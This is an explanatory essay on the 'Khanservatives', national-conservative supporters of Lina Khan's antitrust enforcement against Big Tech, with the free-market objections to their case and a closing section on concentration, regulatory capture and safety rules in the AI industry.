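# The "Khanservatives": national-conservative support for Lina Khan's antitrust policy against Big Tech and in AI

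## Who the Khanservatives were and what they praised in Lina Khan

A "Khanservative" is an American conservative who supports Lina Khan's aggressive approach to antitrust, the law against monopolies and mergers that reduce competition. Khan, a legal scholar, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Joe Biden from June 2021 to January 2025. The name came into wide use in the spring of 2024. Commentators usually apply it to J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio and now vice president; Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri; Matt Gaetz of Florida and Ken Buck of Colorado, both former members of the House of Representatives; and Steve Bannon, who helped lead Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They praised Khan for suing large companies, while most Republicans accused her of abusing her office.

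### The agencies and the test they apply

Two federal agencies enforce US antitrust law: the FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), which Jonathan Kanter led under Biden. The president nominates the FTC's five commissioners, whom the Senate must confirm, and picks one of them as chair. The DOJ sued Google and Apple, while the FTC sued Meta and Amazon. Some conservatives supported the DOJ's suits but refused to support Khan's suits at the FTC.

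Since the late 1970s, courts and agencies have judged business conduct by the consumer welfare standard. The Intercept traces it to the conservative jurist Robert Bork, who argued that judges should ask only whether a company's market power leaves consumers worse off. In his view, the law has no reason to step in if prices are low and quality is good. Some versions of the standard are narrower than others. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs* describes one that considers only prices and output, while the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Five Takeaways from Lina Khan’s House Judiciary Testimony*, a Republican defence of the standard, also counts reduced quality and hampered innovation as harms.

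Khan became known for attacking this test in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a paper she published in 2017 as a law student at Yale. She argued that the standard could not deal with Amazon's growing dominance, and suggested separating the company's own retail business from the marketplace it runs for other sellers, or regulating the company somewhat like a public utility. Members of her school of thought call themselves neo-Brandeisians, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Crane (2025), in *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, names Khan, Kanter and the White House adviser Tim Wu as the school's three central figures in the Biden years. They wanted competition policy to protect workers and small businesses as well as buyers, and they treated concentrated private power as a harm in itself.

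Suppose, for example, that a dominant social network that is free to use buys a two-year-old photo app that is also free and growing fast. The deal leaves the price at zero, so under the consumer welfare standard an enforcer has to show that users will end up with a worse product, or fewer new ones, than they would otherwise have had. That requires predicting the future of a company that has barely started. A neo-Brandeisian can object at once that the network has removed a firm that might have displaced it, and that users and advertisers have one fewer place to go. Deals of this general kind were common. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple each bought hundreds of companies, and until recently the agencies challenged none of the purchases.

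### What Khan's FTC did

Under Trump, the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, for monopolization. A judge dismissed that complaint, and the FTC filed the case again under Khan. Her FTC also started the monopoly suit against Amazon, which 17 states joined. Neither case had reached a judgment when she left office.

In December 2023, the FTC and the DOJ issued new merger guidelines that lowered the level of market concentration at which they presume a deal to be harmful. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in its *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2024), doubted how much weight courts would give them, since courts had disagreed with several of the agencies' recent merger challenges. One federal judge had let Meta buy Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Fresh off a stinging defeat, Biden’s FTC chief Lina Khan*, reported that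 another refused in July 2023 to stop Microsoft's $69 billion takeover of the video game company Activision Blizzard. Khan's clearest wins came in the autumn and winter of 2024, when courts blocked the mergers of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons and of the fashion groups Tapestry and Capri. Her most ambitious rule, a ban on the non-compete agreements that stop employees from joining a rival, never took effect because a court blocked it nationwide.

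Admirers and opponents both described this as a historic burst of enforcement. Gaetz said that Khan had sued big business more aggressively than any chair in a generation, and Singleton (2025), a free-market critic, wrote of a record number of merger lawsuits. Crane examined the figures and concluded instead that the neo-Brandeisians did not increase enforcement, and that there was not a single civil case outside mergers that they both brought and litigated to a conclusion. He acknowledges that data for the last year or so were missing and that important suits were still pending. The kinds of cases and the theories behind them had changed, and the Khanservatives were praising mainly this change.

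### Where the word came from

The Wall Street Journal brought the term to a general readership on 25 March 2024 with *Biden's trustbuster draws unlikely fans*, by Molly Ball and Brody Mullins. The article described "the 'Khanservatives,' as they call themselves" as younger and "Trumpier" Republicans who distrust unfettered markets. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who runs the Digital Progress Institute, then wrote in Newsweek that the Journal had invented the term.

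The term "Khanservatives" was already in use by 8 January 2024, when Norm Singleton of the Market Institute, a free-market group, used it repeatedly in RealClearMarkets' *Do We Really Need a Republican Lina Khan?* He was answering Matt Stoller, an anti-monopoly writer who had once worked alongside Khan. A few months earlier, in Compact's *Where Is the Republican Lina Khan*, Stoller had listed Khan's achievements as though they belonged to Joe Simons, Trump's first FTC chair, before telling his conservative readers that the record was Khan's. Singleton wrote that Stoller wanted the right to "stop being conservatives and become Khanservatives". In early March 2024, RealClearMarkets' *Conservatives Shouldn't Join Khan In Bullying Big Business* included a joke that the magazine The American Conservative should rename itself The American Khanservative. An earlier version of the term, "the Khan-conservatives",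 appeared in September 2022 in RealClearMarkets' *Why Are Conservatives Intent On Cloning Lina Khan at FTC?*, a column about activists who wanted a Big Tech opponent in the vacant Republican seat at the FTC.

All of these early uses are hostile. The Journal reported that the group had adopted the label, but Thayer wrote that same spring that libertarians were using it as an epithet. The best-known remarks in praise of Khan do not contain it.

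The meaning of "Khanservative" has also changed. RealClearMarkets' *Elon Musk Needs to Have a Talk With Trump's Khanservatives* (2025) defines a Khanservative as someone who thinks the right must embrace Khan's aggressive approach. Singleton's definition includes a motive, describing someone who uses neo-Brandeisian methods to advance conservative goals, above all against the "censorship" of conservatives online. Singleton's definition fits some Khanservatives much better than others.

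### The members and what they said

The most quoted praise came from Vance, who said on 27 February 2024 that Khan was one of the few people in the Biden administration "doing a pretty good job". He was speaking at RemedyFest, a technology conference in Washington hosted by the investment firm Bloomberg Beta and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. According to The Hill's *Vance* (2024), he liked her broader understanding of competition and thought that antitrust had become too obsessed with pricing power. *Trump VP pick supports Big Tech antitrust crackdown* (Godoy, 2024) reports that in the same speech he counted workers and the quality of goods among the concerns of antitrust, and rejected the idea that a private company cannot be tyrannical. He said he did not much care whether a threat to people's chance to live good lives came from a public or a private entity.

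Vance's second motive was to end what he saw as monopoly control of information by "an explicitly progressive technology company". Days before the conference, he had called for the breakup of Google after its AI model mixed up the races of historical figures. He also distrusted some of his allies on speech, telling the RemedyFest audience that some people who agreed with him on competition were "a little too pro-censorship". Later that year, while campaigning for the vice presidency in Wisconsin, he praised Khan for staying away from "ridiculous woke stuff" but said that she was sometimes too aggressive with smaller companies and got in the way of capital formation, as Washington Examiner's *Vance praises Biden-appointed FTC Chairwoman Khan for avoiding ‘ridiculous woke stuff’* reported. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and a strict merger policy directly affects venture investors because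 they often make their money when a larger firm buys a start-up. Even so, he and Representative Jim Banks had written to the agencies in August 2023 to welcome more demanding forms for companies that plan to merge. They also asked for particular attention to deals involving Chinese companies, according to The Capitol Forum's *Vance’s Letter to FTC on HSR Form Review* (2024).

Hawley had the longest record on antitrust. He published a book on Theodore Roosevelt in 2008, and as Missouri's attorney general he was the first from either party to open antitrust investigations of Google and Facebook. In 2021 he introduced a Senate bill that would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion and effectively ended the consumer welfare standard. The bill went well beyond anything Khan could have done from the FTC, and would have covered Boeing and Procter & Gamble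 as well as Google. In the Washington Examiner's *The new trustbusters*, Zaid Jilani called him the leader of the party's anti-monopoly faction. His opinion of Khan in office was cooler than Vance's. In early 2024 he told NOTUS, for *The Biden Official With MAGA Admirers*, that he liked the "renewed vigor" on antitrust but considered her leadership a "mixed bag", with too much infighting and more politics than he wanted. He also gave Trump part of the credit, saying in a remark collected by the law firm Steptoe (2024) that Khan had picked up the baton from a DOJ that had sued Google under the previous president.

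Gaetz knew Khan from the House antitrust subcommittee, where she worked as counsel in 2019 and 2020. He praised her work against data brokers, which trade in personal information, and interviewed her on the conservative channel Newsmax in 2023. He hoped that the next chair would continue many of her cases. When critics pointed to her defeats in court, he replied that "sometimes you gotta lose a few of these cases to make good law". Although he liked her targets, he was one of 11 House Republicans who signed a letter to Khan in December 2022 objecting that she was moving merger review away from the consumer welfare standard, according to Shaw and Moore's *Republicans Take Aim at Biden's Antitrust Enforcer*.

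Buck did the most legislative work. As the senior Republican on the same subcommittee, he wrote a package of bills in 2021 with its Democratic chairman, David Cicilline. One bill would have let enforcers stop large platforms from favouring their own products over other sellers' products. Gaetz backed some or all of the package. Buck dated his conversion to a hearing in Colorado in early 2020, where small business owners described what Amazon had done to them. He argued that a free market was impossible until Congress broke up the tech monopolies.

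Bannon held no office and proposed no bill. His clearest statement about Khan came on 31 January 2025, when Trump had returned to the White House and she was leaving office. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him what he would do with a magic wand. Bannon said that he would be "a huge supporter" of Khan staying on with more power, and that the country should break up Silicon Valley. AlterNet's *Bannon is a 'huge supporter' of this Biden admin official* (2025) quotes the exchange.

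Both critics and allies often describe the whole group as national conservatives, the current on the American right that puts nation, family and workers ahead of free markets. The Edmund Burke Foundation published the movement's statement of principles in 2022. Its signers endorse private property and free enterprise, but they deny that the free market can be an absolute and say economic policy must serve the general welfare of the nation. They also accuse transnational corporations of damaging public life, including by censoring political speech. Vance's remarks closely follow the statement, and LPE Project's *The Political Economy of Trad Dad Populism*, a critical account from the left, puts Hawley at the movement's forefront. Buck fits the label badly because he made a free-market case, that small firms could not compete on fair terms.

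### A minority in their own party

The Senate confirmed Khan by 69 votes to 28 on 15 June 2021. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, June 15, 2021* (2021) lists Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rob Portman and John Thune among the 21 Republicans in favour. None of them is a populist, which suggests that the Khanservative faction was smaller than the vote. Roger Wicker had said he supported her because of her focus on the big social media platforms. The vote was also only for a seat on the commission, and Biden made her chair afterwards. Of the five men usually called Khanservatives, only Hawley could vote that day, because Vance was not yet a senator and House members do not vote on nominations. Mike Braun of Indiana, another of the 21, later praised her in 2024.

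Most Republicans in Congress opposed Khan. In 2022 most House Republicans voted against a bill that raised the fees companies pay when they report a merger. Christine Wilson, the FTC's only remaining Republican commissioner, announced her resignation in February 2023 and attacked Khan's "disregard for the rule of law". That April Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the agency over its investigation of Twitter under Elon Musk. In July he called Khan to a hostile hearing, although The American Prospect noted that some Republicans used it to praise her. In a staff report in late October 2024, James Comer's Oversight Committee accused her of trampling on due process and subordinating an independent agency to the Biden White House. Tom Hebert of Americans for Tax Reform, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Against Khanservatism*, described the congressional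 party as "in lockstep" against her, which is a slight overstatement.

Many of these opponents attacked Big Tech as loudly as Vance did. Jordan subpoenaed the heads of the five largest technology companies over content moderation, yet he opposed the Buck and Cicilline bills. Darrell Issa of California called censorship the "singular Big Tech crisis of our times" but rejected the same bills as an expansion of big government. Ted Cruz spoke well of Khan in 2021, voted against her, and later called her "extreme and radical". They thought the problem was how the companies handled speech, often at the request of officials, and wanted to keep government and the platforms apart. To that end, Jordan and Senator Rand Paul proposed a bill to fine or dismiss federal employees who abridged Americans' First Amendment rights.

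Stoller attributed the hostility to Khan partly to donors. Shaw and Moore counted at least $400,000 in contributions from the five companies' employees and political committees to Republicans on Jordan's panel. But Gaetz had also taken money from the committees of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so donations do not explain the split between Khan's Republican supporters and critics very well. Stoller's other explanation, that the older leadership sincerely sees public power as the real threat to liberty, accounts for the split better.

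A few conservatives took positions in between. Senator Mike Lee of Utah voted against Khan and defended the consumer welfare standard, but he also called censorship "a symptom of market power", because a company can risk it only when its users have nowhere else to go. Thayer supported the DOJ's suits against Google and Apple because he thought they stayed within the standard, but he faulted Khan's FTC for propping up competitors instead of helping consumers.

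## The argument for breaking up large technology firms, and the free-market replies

Most Khanservatives argued for breakups in speeches, interviews and posts. Two of Trump's appointees set the case out at length in the spring of 2025: Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner at the FTC, in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025), and Gail Slater, Vance's former economic adviser and the new head of the DOJ Antitrust Division, in *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*, a speech at Notre Dame Law School. Together with remarks by Vance and Hawley, their texts yield an argument with four premises:

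1. A few firms control the channels through which Americans speak and trade. Slater said this of online platforms, and Hawley of social media.
2. Private power on that scale can threaten liberty as state power does. This is Meador's central claim, and Vance made it before him.
3. A test centred on consumer prices misses the harm, above all where the service is free. This was Vance's complaint at RemedyFest.
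4. Antitrust can disperse the power with less standing bureaucracy than regulation needs. This premise is mainly Slater's.

So conservatives should support antitrust enforcement and, where necessary, structural remedies: court orders that break up a firm or make it sell a business.

The critics have different philosophies. The Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the magazine Reason and Norm Singleton defend free markets and distrust most regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defends large companies because it considers them more productive, and it favours industrial policy. ITIF's *“Khanservative” Antitrust Is Not the Answer to the Failure of Neoliberalism* blames free-market orthodoxy for ignoring the loss of American industry, which is closer to Vance's view than to Cato's. ITIF also receives funding from several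 major technology companies, as Godoy reported, so it has an interest in the outcome.

### Control over speech and trade

Senator John Sherman wrote the first federal antitrust law, passed in 1890, to restrain companies that could set prices and shut out rivals. Slater argued that online platforms have more power than this because they also control "the flow of our nation's commerce and communication", including the news that reaches voters. Hawley and Ted Cruz had already complained to the FTC, in a petition quoted in an essay at the Knight First Amendment Institute, that never before had "so few people controlled so much speech".

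Free-market critics answer that users can leave. A RealClearMarkets columnist wrote in 2025 that tech "tyrants" cannot force anyone to use their services and that many conservatives were already moving to smaller platforms. The columnist added that Meta and Alphabet were changing their products to keep up with TikTok. Reason's *The Conservative Antitrust Case Against Big Tech Is a Giant Self-Own* mocks conservatives for using Twitter to complain that Facebook has no alternatives.

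Vance also partly accepted the argument that Google and Facebook are large because of network effects, meaning that a platform becomes more attractive as more people join it. But he recalled advertising-technology start-ups, from his time as an investor, whose projected revenue jumped from $3 million a year to $60 million. They would have looked like good investments in any other sector, but according to CityBeat's *Critical of Big Tech, US Sen. JD Vance Stakes Out Antitrust Position*, he said everyone knew they were "dead companies" because the incumbents were too strong. The story supports the premise for online advertising, but the premise is weaker for social media, since TikTok broke into that market.

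The Cato Institute's *Conservatives Take Aim at Free Markets and Free Speech* (2022) calls content moderation "First Amendment–protected", which would make a platform that removes a post rather like a newspaper that rejects an article. A breakup need not conflict with that right, because each successor company could moderate as it liked. ITIF (2022) summarised this position, before rejecting it, as the view that more and smaller platforms would each control a smaller portion of online speech and have different rules. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to chair the FTC, focused instead on agreements between platforms. In a December 2024 opinion discussed in the Yale Journal on Regulation, he urged the agencies to prosecute any unlawful collusion over moderation. That fits ordinary antitrust law, which treats agreements between rivals more harshly than one company's decisions, but such prosecutions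 would not reach a platform that moderates on its own.

### Private power and state power

Meador asked conservatives, who already believe that big government is bad, to believe the same of big business. He grants that economies of scale are real. But he is not reassured that a company cannot point a gun at anyone when it "can cut you off from commerce, speech, and even your bank account". He thinks the danger lies in how a company uses its power, whether it grew by winning customers or by government favour. Vance added that the market was never as free as its defenders suppose, because the state had granted companies privileges and protection from liability. A coalition led by Russ Vought, a former Trump official, went further and considered the tech companies a greater threat to free speech than government overreach, according to Axios' *Pro-Trump groups put a target on Big Tech* (2021).

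Reason's *Trump's Antitrust Enforcer Says 'Big Is Bad'* rejects the comparison. It argues that the private sphere shrinks when government grows, but Häagen-Dazs can gain market share without anyone losing liberty. Reason adds that Meador gives no principle for deciding when the use of private property becomes what Sherman called a "kingly prerogative".

Meador's legal threshold is monopoly power, which he defines as the ability to control prices or output, and he approvingly cites Brandeis's view that size alone does not break the law. This threshold identifies companies that can overcharge, but it doesn't help decide when a platform's treatment of posts has become tyrannical, which is the harm that drew many conservatives to the subject.

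Both sides cite the Founders. Slater described the Boston Tea Party as partly a revolt against the East India Company's monopoly. Reason's *Trump's 'America First Antitrust' Policy Will Put America Last* replies that the company held its monopoly by royal charter, while today's dominant firms grew almost entirely by enterprise. ITIF's *Toward a Truly “America First” Antitrust* (2025) adds that the Constitution deals with private factions by limiting and dividing government, not by having government weaken them. The two sides disagree partly because the meaning of "monopoly" has changed, so eighteenth-century quotations about it prove little about Google. *Antitrust’s Unconventional Politics*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, explains that the word once meant an exclusive grant from the state and only later came to mean private dominance.

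A harder objection for the Khanservatives is that government was behind the censorship. The RealClearMarkets columnist wrote that many of the worst cases followed pressure from the Biden administration, and concluded that the country needs a "separation of tech and state". Cato Institute's *All Roads Lead to Big Government* treated such contacts as less serious, arguing that the White House could only ask Facebook to remove lawful posts because the First Amendment forbids it to compel their removal. These two replies are hard to reconcile, because if officials could only ask, the companies chose to comply, and conservatives do have a complaint against them.

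Ferguson's argument for more and smaller platforms applies whether or not the critics are right about what happened. He argued, in a remark quoted in Compact, that government can control citizens much more easily "if it only has to coerce a couple of market participants". Hawley (2025), in *Break Up Big Tech Behemoths to Reclaim American Freedom*, likewise expected a breakup to stop officials from using the companies to censor people. It is uncertain how much smaller platforms would help, because an administration can also put pressure on ten companies and can use antitrust law to threaten them.

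### What a price test can and cannot see

Google's search engine is free, so a slanted result never shows up as a higher price. Singleton, writing in RealClearMarkets in 2024, objected that Vance's "holistic" alternative to the consumer welfare standard gives enforcers no clear guidance and so lets them challenge any merger they like. De Rugy (2024), in *Biden's Antitrust Policy Was Politicized and Irresponsible. Will Trump Be Better?*, blamed the retreat from that standard for the FTC's pursuit of Musk's Twitter, an example that should trouble conservatives. According to RealClearMarkets' *Mark Meador and the FTC Scarily Revive Teddy Roosevelt Economics* (2026), Meador would abandon antitrust's "only coherent limiting principle", leaving Trump's regulators free to go after liberal news organisations in the same way.

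That charge fits Vance's remarks better than Meador's essay. Meador keeps consumer welfare as the test but argues that Bork defined it wrongly, by adding the gains of a company's owners to those of its customers. Suppose two firms merge, save $10 million a year in costs, and raise their prices so that customers pay $6 million more for the same goods. The owners gain $16 million and the customers lose $6 million. On Bork's definition, as Meador reads it, the merger adds $10 million to welfare and should go ahead. Meador would count only the customers' loss and block the merger. In a case about wages or supplies, he would ask what happened to the workers or suppliers who deal with the dominant company.

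He also agrees with Bork that judges must not weigh political values against each other, because that is Congress's job. This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, though not all of it. Meador wants enforcers to worry more about letting a harmful merger through than about stopping a harmless one, and Reason objects that this will block efficient deals. His later writing appeals to the "common good", a phrase that ITIF says has no single definite meaning in antitrust. (ITIF also quotes him as calling the Khanservative story "dramatically overblown".)

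The stricter test creates a problem for the argument about speech. A judge could treat politically slanted search results as a decline in quality, but readers who share the slant may like those results better. The judge would then have to decide whose preference counts, which is the kind of political choice that Meador rules out. The lawyer Joel Thayer avoided this problem in Newsweek by defending the DOJ's suits against Google and Apple as ordinary cases about companies that shut out rivals.

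### Antitrust as a substitute for regulation

Slater called antitrust a scalpel and regulation a sledgehammer. An antitrust order binds only a company that broke the law, and only until competition returns, while a regulation covers a whole industry indefinitely. She pointed to the banks that became "too big to fail" before 2008 and prompted many new rules for their industry. She suggested that those rules might have been unnecessary if enforcers had kept the market less concentrated. She also cited the economist George Stigler on regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors.

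The magazine Reason replies that companies can capture antitrust too. Brian Albrecht, an economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told the magazine that before the consumer welfare standard, firms used antitrust to win protection from their rivals. Ethan Yang, an economic commentator, thought antitrust was harder for companies to capture than regulation but more partisan, because agency heads can sue at will and often take orders from the president.

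Slater could answer that the agencies still have to win in court, but a threat can work without a lawsuit. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Antitrust can't fix social media bias*, based on a paper by Neil Chilson and Casey Mattox, recounts how Richard Nixon's staff boasted of using antitrust threats to make NBC broadcast a special on his daughter's wedding and to make CBS listen to the White House about its stories.

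Free-market critics also argue that the same antitrust power passes to whoever wins the next election. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute called antitrust "a very big lever" in Washington Examiner's *Trump can make Big Tech great again*. ITIF's *“Khanservatives” Are Wrong About Big Tech* reminded conservatives that one FTC commissioner already wanted antitrust to "play a role in racial equity". In January 2021, before Khan took office, Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform, the economist Stephen Moore and other free-market activists had already urged Buck and Gaetz not to empower government bureaucrats with their antitrust plans (The Washington Times, 2021).

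Slater's premise also describes her own view better than the politicians' views. In 2021 Vance filed a brief in a lawsuit that sought to have Google declared a public utility, according to Roll Call, and regulators supervise public utilities permanently. Hawley wants to let individuals sue platforms that censored them, which would give courts a lasting role in moderation. A completed breakup is the only available remedy that comes close to the limited government Slater promised.

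### Vance's call to break up Google

On 23 February 2024, while the row over Google's AI-generated images was fresh, Vance wrote on X that it was "time to break Google up". He was sharing a post that accused the company of "rigging" the coming election with left-leaning search results, and he said the matter was more important than any other election integrity issue. At RemedyFest he said Google could hide a live political question from an undecided voter who searches for how Joe Biden's age affects his competence. His proposals there were more conventional. He asked whether Google needed to own YouTube, and wanted to separate the company's lines of business as much as possible. Asked in an October 2024 interview how to prevent censorship by Big Tech, he answered that "you have to break these companies up", according to MLex's *Google needs to be broken up for being 'too big,' 'too powerful'*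 (2024).

If Google had to sell its browser, Chrome, the new owner could make another search engine the default. A voter like the one in his example would then see that engine's results unless they changed the setting. Google would lose some of its audience, but anyone who still used it would get the same ranking as before, including any slant. The new owner might even sell the default position back to Google, which already pays Apple for that position in Safari, unless a court forbade it. Thayer's preferred remedy, letting users choose their default search engine, could achieve much of the same effect without a sale.

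Selling an advertising business would affect search results even less directly. Hawley argued in April 2025 that advertising revenue pays for everything the companies do, including censorship, and that a court ruling against Google's advertising practices might "turn that spigot off". But the ruling concerned the technology that places advertisements on other companies' websites, so Google would still earn money from advertisements beside its own search results. A sale might let publishers keep more of what advertisers pay, which could help small news sites, including conservative ones, but it would not change the order in which Google lists them.

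A sale of YouTube would at least put a different company in charge of moderating videos, so Google's management could no longer set one policy for both search and video. ITIF says the sale would do nothing about bias, and it is right that the new owner might keep the old rules. Neither sale would affect Google's search rankings. To address those, a court would have to help rival search engines grow or split Google's search engine itself, and ITIF warns that a split would destroy the scale that makes it work.

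Even strong competition in search would curb bias only if users noticed it. Vance's voter does not know what Google left out and so has no reason to switch. *J.D. Vance Should Join His Constituents and Embrace Google* (RealClearMarkets, 2024) argues that independent information is easy to get and calls a breakup an odd remedy for an unproven offence. Chilson and Mattox argue that a lack of competition does not cause disputes over moderation.

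Singleton objected to Vance's motive. Because the post had called Google progressive, Singleton inferred that Vance would leave a conservative Google alone. That is a fair reading of the post, but at RemedyFest Vance also gave reasons that would apply to a company of any politics, such as the start-ups that never had a chance.

### Workers, small businesses and the case for size

This argument for breaking up large technology firms does not depend on how platforms moderate content. Slater promised to stand up for consumers, workers, family farms and "Little Tech", the lobbying name for start-ups and their investors. Meador (2025) accused "monstrously swollen firms" of hollowing out communities and distorting labour markets. Slater also quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that cheap goods are not the essence of the American dream. According to an essay in ProMarket, the new enforcers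 value giving people a chance to take part in a market more than making sure it performs well for all consumers.

Meador's legal test would protect small businesses less than his rhetoric suggests. He calls protecting them a valid conservative goal but says judges may not pursue it for its own sake. His test could therefore help a merchant who sells through Amazon, because that merchant is a trading partner, but not a shop that loses customers to Amazon's lower prices.

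ITIF replies that large firms treat workers better. By its figures, people in companies with more than 500 employees earn 38 percent more than those in companies with fewer than 100, and the four largest firms in an industry are on average 37 percent more productive. These figures are evidence against returning to an economy of small shops, but they have little bearing on a breakup of Google, whose parts would still be very large companies. They also do not show what happens to pay when fewer employers compete for the same workers. Slater's best example, a Nevada man whom a jury convicted of conspiring to hold down the wages of home-care nurses, does not support breakups either, because his crime was collusion, which is illegal whatever the size of the firms.

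The arguments about start-ups are more evenly balanced. Many small businesses plan to sell themselves to a larger one. *‘Khanservatives’ Have Radical Economic Beliefs*, Steidler's paper for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argues that a hostile FTC discourages them from taking risks. Meador admits that the hope of a sale has brought start-ups a lot of investment, but he thinks it encourages founders to build small additions to the largest firms' products rather than anything that might replace them.

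The last argument for keeping large firms intact is competition with China. ITIF argues that only very large companies can pay for the research needed to stay ahead, and counts China as the leading producer in seven of ten strategically important industries. Slater answered in an interview that Americans should have more confidence in their system and not "become more like China" to compete with it. ITIF replied that China heavily subsidises its largest companies, and that nobody in Washington plans to subsidise the smaller firms a breakup would create.

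The two sides draw opposite lessons from telecommunications. Meador cites research finding that patenting in the sector rose 19 percent after the breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T. ITIF lists telecommunications equipment among the industries in which it says the United States lost its lead because of overzealous antitrust. Both could be right, since a country can invent more while manufacturing less.

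## AI: market concentration, regulatory capture and open models

No firm yet had a monopoly in AI when Khan's FTC turned to it, and she wanted to stop the largest technology firms from gaining one through their control of what AI developers need. Vance also feared a monopoly but thought safety rules might lead to one. He hoped to prevent this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which politicians usually call "open source". Hawley had sounded like Vance on Google, but he wanted safety rules for AI and distrusted open models.

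### Control of chips, data and customers

To build and sell a large AI model, a company needs customers, a great deal of data and many specialised chips, which it usually rents from a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud providers, and Google and Microsoft can also put an AI model into a search engine or office software that people already use. In a joint statement in July 2024, Khan, Kanter and the British and European competition authorities warned that firms that control chips, computing power or data could keep rivals out of AI, and that established firms could steer their existing customers towards their own models.

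Khan's main evidence came from a study of three partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In January 2024 the FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information about the deals, and its staff reported a year later, three days before Trump's inauguration. They found that the investors had obtained rights to equity or a share of revenue, and in some cases consultation rights or exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's own cloud services, so part of each investment came back as sales. The staff thought such terms could make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider, and could leave other start-ups short of computing power and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

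Trump's White House was less worried about concentration in AI. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of its National Economic Council, said at an antitrust event in March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" (companies that build the most advanced models) and said one of them overtook another on some benchmark every week.

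Anthropic's rise supports Baasch. OpenAI had a long head start, yet by September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race. But Anthropic relied partly on Amazon's and Google's money and data centres, the dependence that Khan's staff had described. Five labs can compete hard for customers while most of them pay two or three cloud companies for computing power. Baasch's count is a good reply to anyone who expects a single company to own the best model, but it shows little about who controls the computing power.

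Khan's merger policy may also have hurt the challengers. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, Morgan Reed, who runs a trade group for app developers, called the FTC's proposed new merger forms "terrible" for small AI companies (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, 2025). He said the forms would put investors off by in effect capping a start-up's success at $119 million, the size above which companies had to report a deal. That overstates the effect, because companies above the threshold have to file papers and wait, but most deals then go ahead. Vance had welcomed the same forms in his letter to the agencies a year earlier, but he did not bring them up when he questioned Reed at the hearing.

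### Safety rules that protect incumbents

Vance asked Reed about regulatory capture, though without using the term. He granted that AI has real dangers, such as more believable chatbots that help predators reach children, but worried that this legitimate concern would lead to rules that "entrench the tech incumbents". He had noticed that the chief executives who came to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" often ran companies that already had an advantage in AI. If Congress acted under pressure from them, he said, it would benefit the incumbents rather than consumers.

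As vice president, JD Vance repeated this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the other governments there that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, they should ask whether it would benefit their people or the incumbent.

Fixed costs explain how this could happen. Suppose a new law obliges every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.004 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that takes in $10 million, and it could easily decide whether the start-up finds investors or closes down. The large company might then support the law for that advantage alone. Licensing could have a similar effect. Reed told the senators that if a federal agency had to license large language models, the companies able to get a licence would "just happen" to be those worth trillions of dollars.

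Many conservatives who opposed Khan believed this too. At the same hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and Big Tech to crowd out competitors. Ted Cruz, who had voted against Khan, said much the same in his opening statement, and also objected to a privacy bill because it would give the FTC too much power. The capture argument therefore does little to distinguish a Khanservative from an ordinary free-market Republican. It fits free-market views even better, since it is an argument for fewer rules.

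It also proves less than Vance suggested. A drug company may favour strict safety trials because its smaller rivals cannot afford them, but the trials still keep dangerous drugs off the market. Whether a rule is worth having depends on the harm it prevents and the burdens it imposes, and its supporters' motives are only a reason to check both more carefully. Large companies also do not always ask for more regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, another witness that day, said some of them were telling policymakers to ignore how they train their models and look only at what the models produce. In that case, Vance's advice to distrust what incumbents request would be a reason to support regulation.

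Congress can also exempt small firms or give them simpler rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the senators that they needed a tiered system because Google, Meta and Amazon can comply with far more detailed rules than a small business can. If the law in the example applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing and a company just above that threshold would pay 0.4 percent of its revenue.

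Thresholds became the main point in a dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, at least for that law. The two men were still arguing in August 2026, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, partly sided with Amodei, pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

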